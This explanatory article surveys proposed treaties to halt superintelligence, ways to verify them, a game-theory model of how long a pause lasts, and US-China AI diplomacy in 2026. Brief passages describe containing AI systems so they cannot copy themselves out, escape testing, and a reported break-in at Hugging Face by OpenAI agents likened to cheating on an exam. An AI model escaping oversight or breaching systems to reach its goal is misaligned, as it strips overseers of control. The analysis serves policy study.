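Article XII lets any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence take "protective actions" without asking the Council first. The member should begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council unless there is no time. As a last resort, it may hack the project to sabotage it, seize chips or bomb data centres. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and why, stop once the threat has gone, and not use the operation to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

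Scher and colleagues justify this with precedents such as Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A strike on a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war, and a promise not to retaliate is unlikely to reassure a government that is being bombed. The threat of force is therefore much more credible against smaller countries than against China or the United States.

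A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making machines. Scher and colleagues found no earlier treaty with such demanding exit terms. They note that North Korea left the NPT and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. A superpower that had decided to race would have even less reason to destroy its chips first. For negotiators who want stronger guarantees, Scher and colleagues suggest giving each side a switch that can permanently disable the other's chips, making chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, or putting important data centres in third countries.

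Only members of the coalition could own or make AI chips in large numbers, and they would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to other countries. Non-members could still rent computing power in monitored data centres, though the coalition could end that too. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every country to join once the United States and China have, partly to get chips and partly because their governments will come to understand the danger. Any non-member that tried to build superintelligence would face the same sanctions and attacks as a member that cheated.

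The NPT probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs without joining, and MIRI thinks even one such exception would be too many with superintelligence. Chips are easier to control than uranium, however. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Anyone outside the agreement would have to build this industry from scratch. Chip controls would fail if someone found a way to build dangerous AI with few chips, so the research limits matter just as much.

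### How the agreement might start

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all this at once. They sketch one possible path:

1. The two leaders declare that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections, and both countries start tracking chips.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems, and warn each other before large training runs.
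3. The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers work on alignment, and governments prepare for unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence once it can do so safely.

Arms control has usually developed gradually, which is awkward for people with short timelines. Scher and colleagues argue that countries must stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because policing its use is much harder than preventing its creation. Years of building trust might use up the time the agreement is supposed to save. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly, for instance after an alarming accident, and that a finished text would then be ready.

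The restrictions would have no fixed end date and might last for decades, until alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't want to rely on it being long enough.

### What it would cost

MIRI concedes that the world would lose useful AI, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that inspections might leak secrets. The United States would also give up its technological lead. Scher and colleagues don't explain this loss at length, but it follows from the training limits. American labs have far more computing power than Chinese ones, but they could no longer use that advantage to train better models, because both countries would be under the same limits. The United States could still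 use its chips to run more copies of existing models.

Scher and colleagues also admit that a government could abuse the agreement, since an autocrat would find it useful to have AI chips gathered in a few places, their use monitored and researchers tracked. They argue that continuing on the present path is riskier for freedom, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, and nobody could overrule them. They add that countries could limit the abuse by defining the new powers narrowly and making their use public.

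This reply addresses readers who think people could control a superintelligence. If MIRI is right that nobody could, the choice would be between some risk of authoritarian rule and a large risk of extinction. Someone who thinks superintelligence is far away should judge the agreement very differently, because it would create new surveillance powers now to prevent a danger that, in their view, might not arrive for decades.

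### Is the agreement too weak?

Scher and colleagues also consider the opposite objection, that the agreement is too mild for the danger they describe. It would leave millions of chips intact, so a government that broke the agreement could start training immediately. If countries destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others plenty of time to intervene.

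A country that seized 100,000 H100-equivalents in its own monitored sites could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. The first stage of the complaints procedure would take five of those days if the accused country used all the time it is allowed. Inspectors would probably notice the breach on the first day, but nobody knows whether a run of that size could produce superintelligence. The other members might have to choose within days between attacking a nuclear power and trusting that the run would fail.

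Scher and colleagues reply that a treaty that let existing AI keep running would be easier to pass, and that good monitoring and the will to enforce it would be enough. But if they are right that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whoever built it, the benefits of today's AI are small compared with an extra decade of warning. Their choice makes more sense as a judgement about what governments would accept.

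The agreement's other weakness is that it mainly limits training. Models can also do better by using more computing power when they answer, which the draft was not designed to control. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were too weak to speed up AI research much, but Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun using their best models to train the next ones. Scher and colleagues warned that their design would work if governments adopted it soon but might not if they waited.

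### Three other designs

PauseAI wants all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty at a summit. Its limit of 10^25 FLOP is ten times higher than MIRI's, but the safety agency it proposes would also have to approve much smaller training runs, perhaps of any model with more than a billion parameters (GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion). PauseAI thinks training a superintelligence may one day cost only a few thousand dollars. It suggests that governments then consider restricting the publication of new training methods and the improvement of computer hardware. MIRI would impose similar restrictions from the start. PauseAI's proposal includes many ways to detect secret training runs but no penalties for countries that refuse to sign.

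*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in 2024, begins with national laws. Governments would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years, ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, and license the most powerful models that remain legal. They would then build international institutions strong enough to keep the prohibition in place. Researchers would wait until those institutions exist before working towards very powerful AI that people can control.

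The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" differs most from MIRI's draft because it accepts that superintelligence will come. The project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a scenario in which the United States makes good decisions and other countries behave as they realistically would. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues present this as a recommendation, not a forecast.

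Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes a deal in which America proposes joint control of AI in the late 2020s and China agrees. The two countries jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training better models there, under a limit on capability that both governments raise together. According to Axios' *First look*, Kokotajlo wants the companies to be open about everything except their models' weights.

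In the mid-2030s the two countries stop at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. They use millions or billions of copies for alignment research, inside guarded data centres with connections too slow for a model to copy itself out. The world builds superintelligence only after this research has succeeded. Alexander describes an economy that grows by 100% or more in some years of the 2030s, so this would be a slowdown only compared with an uncontrolled race.

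| | MIRI's draft | PauseAI | *A Narrow Path* | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | United States and China | All UN members, though single countries should pause now | National governments, then international institutions | United States and China |
| Training | Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Ban above 10^25 FLOP or 10^12 parameters unless safety is guaranteed | Ban on superintelligence and on AI that improves AI; licences for powerful models | Rising ceiling, then a pause at the level of top experts |
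| Research on better AI methods | Restricted | Possible limits on publication later | Ban on using AI to improve AI | Continues under joint supervision |
| How long | Until it is safe, possibly decades | Until it is safe, possibly for ever | At least 20 years | Superintelligence around 2040 |
| Against cheats | Sanctions, sabotage, force | Detection, but no stated penalties | Law at home, oversight abroad | Each side can disable the other's chips |

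MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree first about how long a treaty can last. Alexander thinks the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran survived only a few years. He adds that China might hide 1.5% of its chips, and that a secret project using them might reach a decisive advantage in only a little more than a decade. Plan A therefore has to be finished before the agreement fails. MIRI can point to the NPT, which has lasted since 1970, but it also notes that in 2019 America left a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles that was meant to be permanent.

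They also disagree about whether an AI could be capable enough to solve alignment and still weak enough to guard. Scher and colleagues think that early human-level systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous. They also doubt that anyone could be sure such systems were trying to help. Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the plan doesn't depend on trusting the AI systems, because people and other AI systems would watch everything they do, and security teams would keep testing whether they could escape. He accepts that these measures would not contain a true superintelligence.

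Plan A would enforce the agreement through "mutually assured compute destruction". Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* describes an arrangement in which America would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and Chinese data centres would go to Canada. The American chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. A country that broke the deal would quickly lose its computing power, which deals with the breakout problem in MIRI's draft.

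Plan A lets the world go on building chips, so if the deal collapsed, both countries would have far more computing power than they have now and could build superintelligence much faster. Forethought points out that this hardly matters to someone who thinks extinction is 99% likely without a deal, but for someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects gradual progress, a failed Plan A could be worse than no plan.

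Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that data centres that are easy to destroy may not make anyone safer. Unlike nuclear weapons, they could not survive a first strike, so each country might be tempted to seize or wreck the other's during a false alarm. He also doubts that Canada and Mongolia would agree to host them.

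## Could each side check that the other had stopped?

No government would stop just because a rival promised to, so the agreements in the previous section all depend on verification, or checking that the other parties are complying. Anthropic raised doubts about verification in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," the company wrote, according to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Anthropic added that whoever secretly carried on while others paused could take the lead. The treaty that removed American and Soviet medium-range missiles took decades of preparation, and Anthropic doesn't think the world has that long.

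Inspectors would have to establish where the AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether banned research continues. Aaron Scher, lead author on MIRI's draft treaty, has surveyed the methods for all three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers the chips, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) covers the research. Both assume that the cheater could be a government with billions of dollars to spend. Scher wants such a treaty to work, so the difficulties he concedes are stronger evidence than his optimism.

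### Where are the chips?

Each country could declare its data centres and the number of AI chips in each. Inspectors would count the chips, check the identity numbers of a random sample, and install cameras and guarded gates to prevent chips from being removed. This needs no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The harder problem is political, because both governments would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive buildings.

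Chips could also help reveal their own location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the time each answer took would show roughly where the chip was. No inspector would need to enter the building. But each chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key that even a powerful government could not extract, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough. In November 2024 they thought this method was at least two years away. They suggested a faster route: putting a small secure processor next to each existing chip inside a tamper-proof case, which they expected to take one or two years to develop and another year to install.

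New chips are the easiest to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, think that governments could track new chips and monitor declared ones even if dangerous AI came to need much less computing power. Chips that countries already own but don't declare are the weak point. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributes another 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

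Those million chips probably have many owners, most with nothing to hide, but nobody can be sure. By MIRI's figures, a tenth of the chips working together could exceed the training limit in its draft within a few hours. Satellites can find the largest data centres, but smaller ones are much harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government were determined to hide even a fairly large site, nobody could completely rule out its existence. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely on tracking chips from the factory, and use searches for secret buildings as a supplement.

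If inspectors tracked every new chip, the danger from undeclared chips would shrink over time, because a secret project would be limited to the chips it had when the agreement began, and these would wear out.

### What are the chips doing?

Under most proposals, people could keep using existing AI models, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work from banned training runs. The surest method is to switch chips off and check that they stay off, but this would be very expensive because companies and public services use AI every day.

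Scher and Thiergart describe several less drastic methods:

- A data centre could keep a log of every job its chips do, and show that too little time is unaccounted for to fit in a banned run. Inspectors would repeat some of the logged jobs in a separate data centre that both governments trust, which would report only whether the results matched. Both countries would have to be convinced that this data centre leaked nothing, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".
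- Engineers could divide chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Answering a user's question in text sends little data between groups, whereas a large training run sends a great deal. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code.
- Inspectors could measure the electricity that chips use. They would first record the pattern while they reviewed the code of an approved job, and afterwards watch only for changes in the pattern.
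- Secure processors beside the chips could record what the chips do or block forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

Scher and Thiergart consider the slow connections one of the best options if governments need something soon, since the equipment mostly exists. But they would hinder some permitted uses, such as AI that works with images and video, and could become ineffective if companies changed how they train models.

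The other methods are still at the research stage. Several recent papers cover electrical measurements, including *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026). *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world as evidence of what its chips are doing. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues wrote that the available methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing.

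Koopmanschap and Barten worry more about hidden sites than monitored ones, because inspectors who lost confidence in a monitored site could have its power cut.

### Has banned research stopped?

Research is harder to check than training because much of it needs few chips. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft requires countries to register only clusters of more than 16 chips, so counting chips would not reveal such work.

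A discovery made on a few chips is still far from a more powerful AI system. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and people at AI companies say that finding the good ones takes much more computing power. Using a secret discovery at full scale would probably require a large data centre. If inspectors monitored all large data centres, they could review their training code for unpublished, undeclared methods.

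The number of people to watch is also fairly small, in the thousands or tens of thousands by Scher's estimate. Governments could quickly start using some of his 28 proposed methods, such as interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence and rewarding whistleblowers. America's securities regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that countries could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. AI companies would have to accept resident auditors and get their research plans approved in advance.

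Scher thinks a legal ban, with the threat of prison and the loss of investment, would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Progress would continue, but much more slowly. MIRI's draft estimates that efficiency now triples in a year. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the same gain would take at least ten years.

This reasoning assumes that people do the research, but Scher expects AI systems to do much or even all of it by the time an agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any staff, so there would be few people to interview and few potential whistleblowers. Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge, especially if AI systems become good at AI research before governments act.

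The table sorts the main methods by how soon governments could use them.

| What inspectors have to check | Available now or with minor changes | Needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Declarations, chip counts, cameras, tracking from the factory | Chips that securely report their own location |
| What the chips are doing | Switching chips off, slow connections between groups | Repeating jobs in a data centre both sides trust, secure processors, reliable electrical measurements |
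| Whether banned research continues | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, resident auditors | Automatic review of all research code, monitoring of AI systems that could do research |

Checks on research are also the easiest to abuse. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. An inspector who reads a company's code to look for banned methods also learns how its best models work.

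### What carries over from nuclear arms control?

Many of these methods come from treaties on other weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to watch the other, and later treaties, up to New START, kept that rule. Satellites can also monitor big data centres, chip factories and power stations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared nuclear material, sends inspectors and installs cameras, and an AI agency could do the same for chips. The IAEA also takes environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared nuclear work, but this method doesn't carry over because AI chips are hard to tell apart from other computers at a distance.

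The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher cites this as a model for searches of suspected AI projects, but no country has ever requested such an inspection.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for AI than it was for missiles. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build one. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of AI code and weights to that of nuclear weapon locations, so they favour methods that would tell inspectors only whether a site had complied.

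In September 2026 the two governments discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents, a first step much simpler than inspection. It was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* compares the mechanism to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. The hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, but Washington and Beijing have no shared definition of an AI incident.

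Anthropic is right that training runs are harder to spot by satellite than missile silos. But a large run needs thousands of chips from a handful of factories, so a treaty could track the chips instead. Anthropic's point about time is harder to answer, because Scher and Thiergart admit that most of the methods they describe need years of development. They reply that extra access, such as inspectors inside data centres, can often make up for missing technology if governments will allow it.

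### How much certainty is enough?

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to lead Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks a pact could work without trust. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that restraint makes sense when each side has "sufficient confidence" that the other is restrained too. Perfect verification is impossible, but an agreement only has to make cheating risky and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice.

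Wagman thinks the two governments need to agree only on the disasters that neither wants, such as AI systems that copy themselves, escape oversight or make catastrophic biological attacks possible. They don't need to agree about privacy, censorship or the military use of AI. Negotiators would choose early warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs showed that danger was growing faster than safeguards, companies would have to slow or pause specified kinds of work.

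Wagman proposes slowing AI development rather than halting it, and MIRI would object that nobody knows how far a company can safely go. Her pact would be harder to check than a halt in one respect, because outsiders can count chips more easily than they can measure how much research an AI system does. But a halt would have to meet her standard of proof too. She doesn't say how much confidence is enough, and a recent economic model is an attempt to calculate it.

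### A model of how long an agreement lasts

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. It has less to learn as it gets closer, so in the model it would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped.

If both countries agreed to pause, either could secretly continue. The response window is the time the other country has to discover this and restart its own programme before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. If the cheater is the country that is behind, Gan sets the window equal to the time that country needs to catch up.

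Gan gives each country 1 point for surviving and 4 points for control of the future, which the two share equally unless one of them gets away with cheating. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one country develops AI alone and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 points and pausing costs 0.2. The outcomes are therefore worth:

- Both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.
- Both race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0.
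- A country that cheats and succeeds: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.
- A country that keeps its word while the other cheats: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both race. A cheat therefore gets 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 if not, while complying is worth 2.5. Cheating and complying have the same expected value when the chance of being caught in time is 32%, since (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32. By Gan's reckoning, the confidence needed in catching a cheat can be quite low.

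Even that much confidence costs money. Each country gains 1.5 points from a pause compared with a race, so it will spend no more than 1.5 on monitoring. At Gan's assumed price, that buys inspections that would take 18 months on average to find a secret project. Those inspections have at least a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time only if the window is 6.89 months or longer, a threshold Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

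The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because countries keep building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Each year, a secret project could therefore advance twice as fast as the year before. The follower's models stay just as far behind the leader's, but a follower that started cheating in the second year would have many more chips and would catch up sooner.

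The table reproduces Gan's main example. The third column gives the required monitoring as the average time inspectors would take to find a secret project. The fourth gives the value of the pause after paying for monitoring, which has to be at least 1.0, the value of a race.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Average time to discovery that deters cheating (months) | Value of the pause | Does it hold? |
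|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the two countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, close to the end of the three-year pause that Gan assumes. If it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. The agreement would end at month 10.9 if there were a two-month delay in restarting a stopped programme, or if computing power doubled every three months. If both countries also had to do the same safety research, a pause would be safer and worth more, and it would last until month 25.5. Plan A would need a five-year pause.

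### An agreement between equals

An agreement is harder to sustain when the two countries are closely matched. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement could never start at Gan's assumed price, though it could at half that price.

If the countries' models are equally good as well, a cheat is ahead from the first day. Gan therefore asks how long a lead has to be before it is decisive. The agreement can start only if that lead, D, is at least as long as the critical window. With Gan's numbers, the month in which it ends is:

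12 × log₂[(2^(D/12) − 1) ÷ (2^(6.89/12) − 1)]

If a 12-month lead is decisive, the fraction is 1 ÷ 0.489 = 2.04, and the agreement lasts 12.4 months. It lasts 5.7 months if a nine-month lead is decisive and 22.8 months if an 18-month lead is. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement can't start.

Lawfare argued that nearly level rivals should race less, but Gan's result suggests they would also find it harder to guarantee a joint stop. Gan's result gives halt advocates a reason to want an agreement while America is still ahead. It also supports chip controls and better security against copying, since both would make a follower take longer to catch up.

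### How far to trust the model

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration and took the six-month gap from the AI Futures Project, so the end dates are not predictions of how long a real treaty would last. They also depend on how dangerous governments think a race is. In a version where racing carries a 28% risk of catastrophe and a pause is worth less, the agreement lasts little more than a few days. In another, racing carries an 80% risk, and restarting the race would be so dangerous that a cheat would not believe the other side's threat to do it. The threat becomes believable after six months of safety research, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

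A government that feared a race as much as halt advocates do would have less reason to cheat, though its threats might also seem the least believable. If the risk of developing AI alone were above 34% instead of 20%, and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, a country that cheated successfully would do worse than one that complied. But both governments would have to believe this.

Deterring cheating is also a weaker goal than preventing it. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 points on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Anyone who thinks a single secret superintelligence would kill everyone would want the stricter standard.

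Gan's model probably overestimates how fast secret projects would move. It assumes a cheating country can use its normal research effort, which grows with the country's total computing power. If inspectors monitored every declared data centre and tracked every new chip, a secret project would have only its hidden chips, and that stock would not grow. The window in the model shrinks only because computing power keeps growing. The production cap that MIRI's draft allows could slow or stop that growth, but Plan A would not.

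## Would Beijing and Washington agree?

Inspections would be useless if neither government wanted to stop. Halt advocates think both have a reason to stop, because an AI system that nobody can control would threaten the Chinese Communist Party as much as the American government. Writers in Party publications discussed that danger several times in 2026 but recommended regulating AI while continuing to develop it. President Trump announced in November that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. At the same press conference he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". SI, short for "super intelligence", is his name for AI of every kind.

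### What Chinese scientists and Party writers fear

Some prominent Chinese AI scientists share the fear of extinction. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a professor at Renmin University who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum there in July 2026 that there had always been a risk that AI would replace humans and cause their extinction, and that people must not forget their responsibility to control it. Guancha's *The Risk That AI Replaces Humans and Causes Extinction Has Always Existed* (2026) reported his remarks, so the subject is evidently not taboo in China, though neither man speaks for the government.

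Xi's words are better evidence. When he opened the World AI Conference that month, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans that would keep AI "always under human control". He made the same point to Trump in Shenzhen in November, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Halt advocates can read this phrase as support for their argument, but Xi may mean something broader. From the Party's point of view, a chatbot that spreads banned political opinions is also out of control, and Beijing can deal with that without halting AI development.

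Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party's main theoretical journal, Qiushi, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). It warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. It added that no country could contain such risks alone. The warning is very close to what MIRI says about recursive self-improvement and alignment.

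In July, Qiushi's website had published an article for a wider audience about the break-in at Hugging Face, Zhong Yan's *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (2026). Zhong compared OpenAI's agents to a student who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong also explained Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paperclips because making paperclips is its only goal. After citing both Hinton and the sceptic Yann LeCun, Zhong concluded that loss of control was a real risk and no longer science fiction.

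Zhong also used the break-in to criticise the United States, saying its market-led policy was very likely to make AI "go off the rails". Qing similarly blamed "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. Beijing gives up nothing by issuing warnings that embarrass a rival, so these warnings are weaker evidence of its intentions than a restriction on Chinese companies would be.

### Regulation alongside development

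Neither writer wants China to slow down. Zhong wrote that the answer was to regulate AI faster as it develops, and certainly not to refuse to develop or use it. Qing recommended leaving industry reasonable room to experiment and drawing red lines that nobody may cross, but did not say where the lines should be. They could prohibit superintelligence, or they could cover only narrower matters such as faking politicians' voices.

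The People's Daily took the same position on 1 December. In *Accelerate the Building of a Safe and Controllable AI Development System*, Zhang Hongshi (2026), who heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wanted regulators to monitor high-risk systems closely, record what those systems do and make sure people can take over. Zhang also wanted safety technology to develop in step with AI, which would allow much more capable AI as long as safety research kept up.

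Qing's approach to diplomacy is a poor fit for people who expect superintelligence soon. Governments would begin with uncontroversial subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, then use the trust they gained to tackle harder ones. A halt to AI training is among the hardest, so it would come late. Qing called the global governance of AI a long-term project with no standard answer.

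Some of Qing's other principles conflict with MIRI's draft treaty. Qing thinks each country should choose how to regulate AI, but MIRI would let American inspectors veto training runs in Chinese data centres. Qing also prefers the United Nations, and the World AI Cooperation Organization that China launched in Shanghai in 2026, to small groups of countries that bypass them. MIRI's council would begin with only two members, though China might mind this less if it were one of them. PauseAI's plan for a treaty among all UN members fits Qing's principles better.

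Chinese companies are still trying to catch up with American ones. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese researchers who doubt that their laboratories could achieve recursive self-improvement cite a lack of infrastructure, not the danger. Chinese developers also publish many of their models' weights, which nobody can withdraw after release. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) noted that they do this partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and modify the models.

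Beijing has given one sign that it might restrict its own companies. According to *China's Jensen Huang Caper*, an opinion column in Hindustan Times, China recently drafted rules that would let it halt exports of open-weight models if necessary. Such rules would show that Beijing was willing to give up some commercial influence for security. But they would only keep models from foreigners, and Chinese laboratories could go on training them.

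### Could Beijing enforce a halt at home?

China already regulates AI, which should make a treaty easier to carry out. For example, it has a system for registering algorithms, which Zhang wants to improve. But none of the measures Zhang lists would cap the computing power used in training or ban AI above a certain level of capability. China would have to add such limits and enforce them.

In 2025 a participant in a policy exercise tested *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's plan for a 20-year prohibition, against the way China's political system works. The analysis found four assumptions that might fail:

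- *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators who are independent of politicians. China has no such regulators, and its AI agencies enforce rules in bursts that follow the Party's priorities. When financial regulators stopped the stock market launch of Ant Group in 2020, it was after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them and alarmed the central authorities.
- The plan assumes that local officials will carry out national rules. Beijing rewards them for growth and investment, so they may protect a successful AI company. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors to protect local industry.
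- The plan expects companies to police themselves. A Chinese laboratory might train several models below the legal limit, pass its audits and then merge them into one that is far more capable. The online retailer Pinduoduo built apps that exploited weaknesses in Android phones to collect users' data.
- The plan deals with cheating by national governments only after the treaty system exists. China depends on foreign chips now, but once it can make its own it will have less to lose by leaving.

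The analysis also suggested remedies. Compliance with the clean-air campaign improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, bypassing local governments. China's civil nuclear industry is well regulated by most accounts, and international inspectors work there alongside Chinese agencies that answer to the Party. The Party's committees inside technology companies could also enforce a halt. A centralised state might therefore find it easier than America to stop its companies, as long as its leaders really wanted to.

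MIRI's draft avoids the first problem by relying on American inspectors in Chinese data centres instead of Chinese regulators. It still faces the fourth. If China's willingness to comply falls as its chip industry grows, an agreement is best made early, as Gan's model of a closing window also implies. The participant only estimated that Chinese companies are more likely than others to evade the rules, and the analysis concluded that Washington and the leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle than Beijing.

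### Three summits in six months

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first meeting set the tone for the relationship but did little about AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) reported that the two leaders wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the visit had given the two governments a more pragmatic framework for talks about AI and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new consultation channels would achieve much.

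The Washington summit dealt with AI more directly. The White House said a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Dialogue would cover the technology's risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

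The Dialogue's name is misleading. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the Dialogue is about AI in general. Halt advocates use the word much more narrowly, and their demand is now harder to explain because a prohibition on superintelligence sounds like a ban on chatbots. Talking Points Memo's opinion article *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* argues that the new name also makes superintelligence seem normal. When the White House calls it something America should build, people ask how to win instead of whether to build it.

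The two presidents talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In its account of the meeting, Beijing called for more coordination to manage AI risks and keep the technology under human control, but did not mention the dispute over chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Trump told reporters about the joint guardrails and said the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". This was a change from his earlier insistence that regulation would help China overtake America, but he gave no details of the guardrails or when they would apply, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted.

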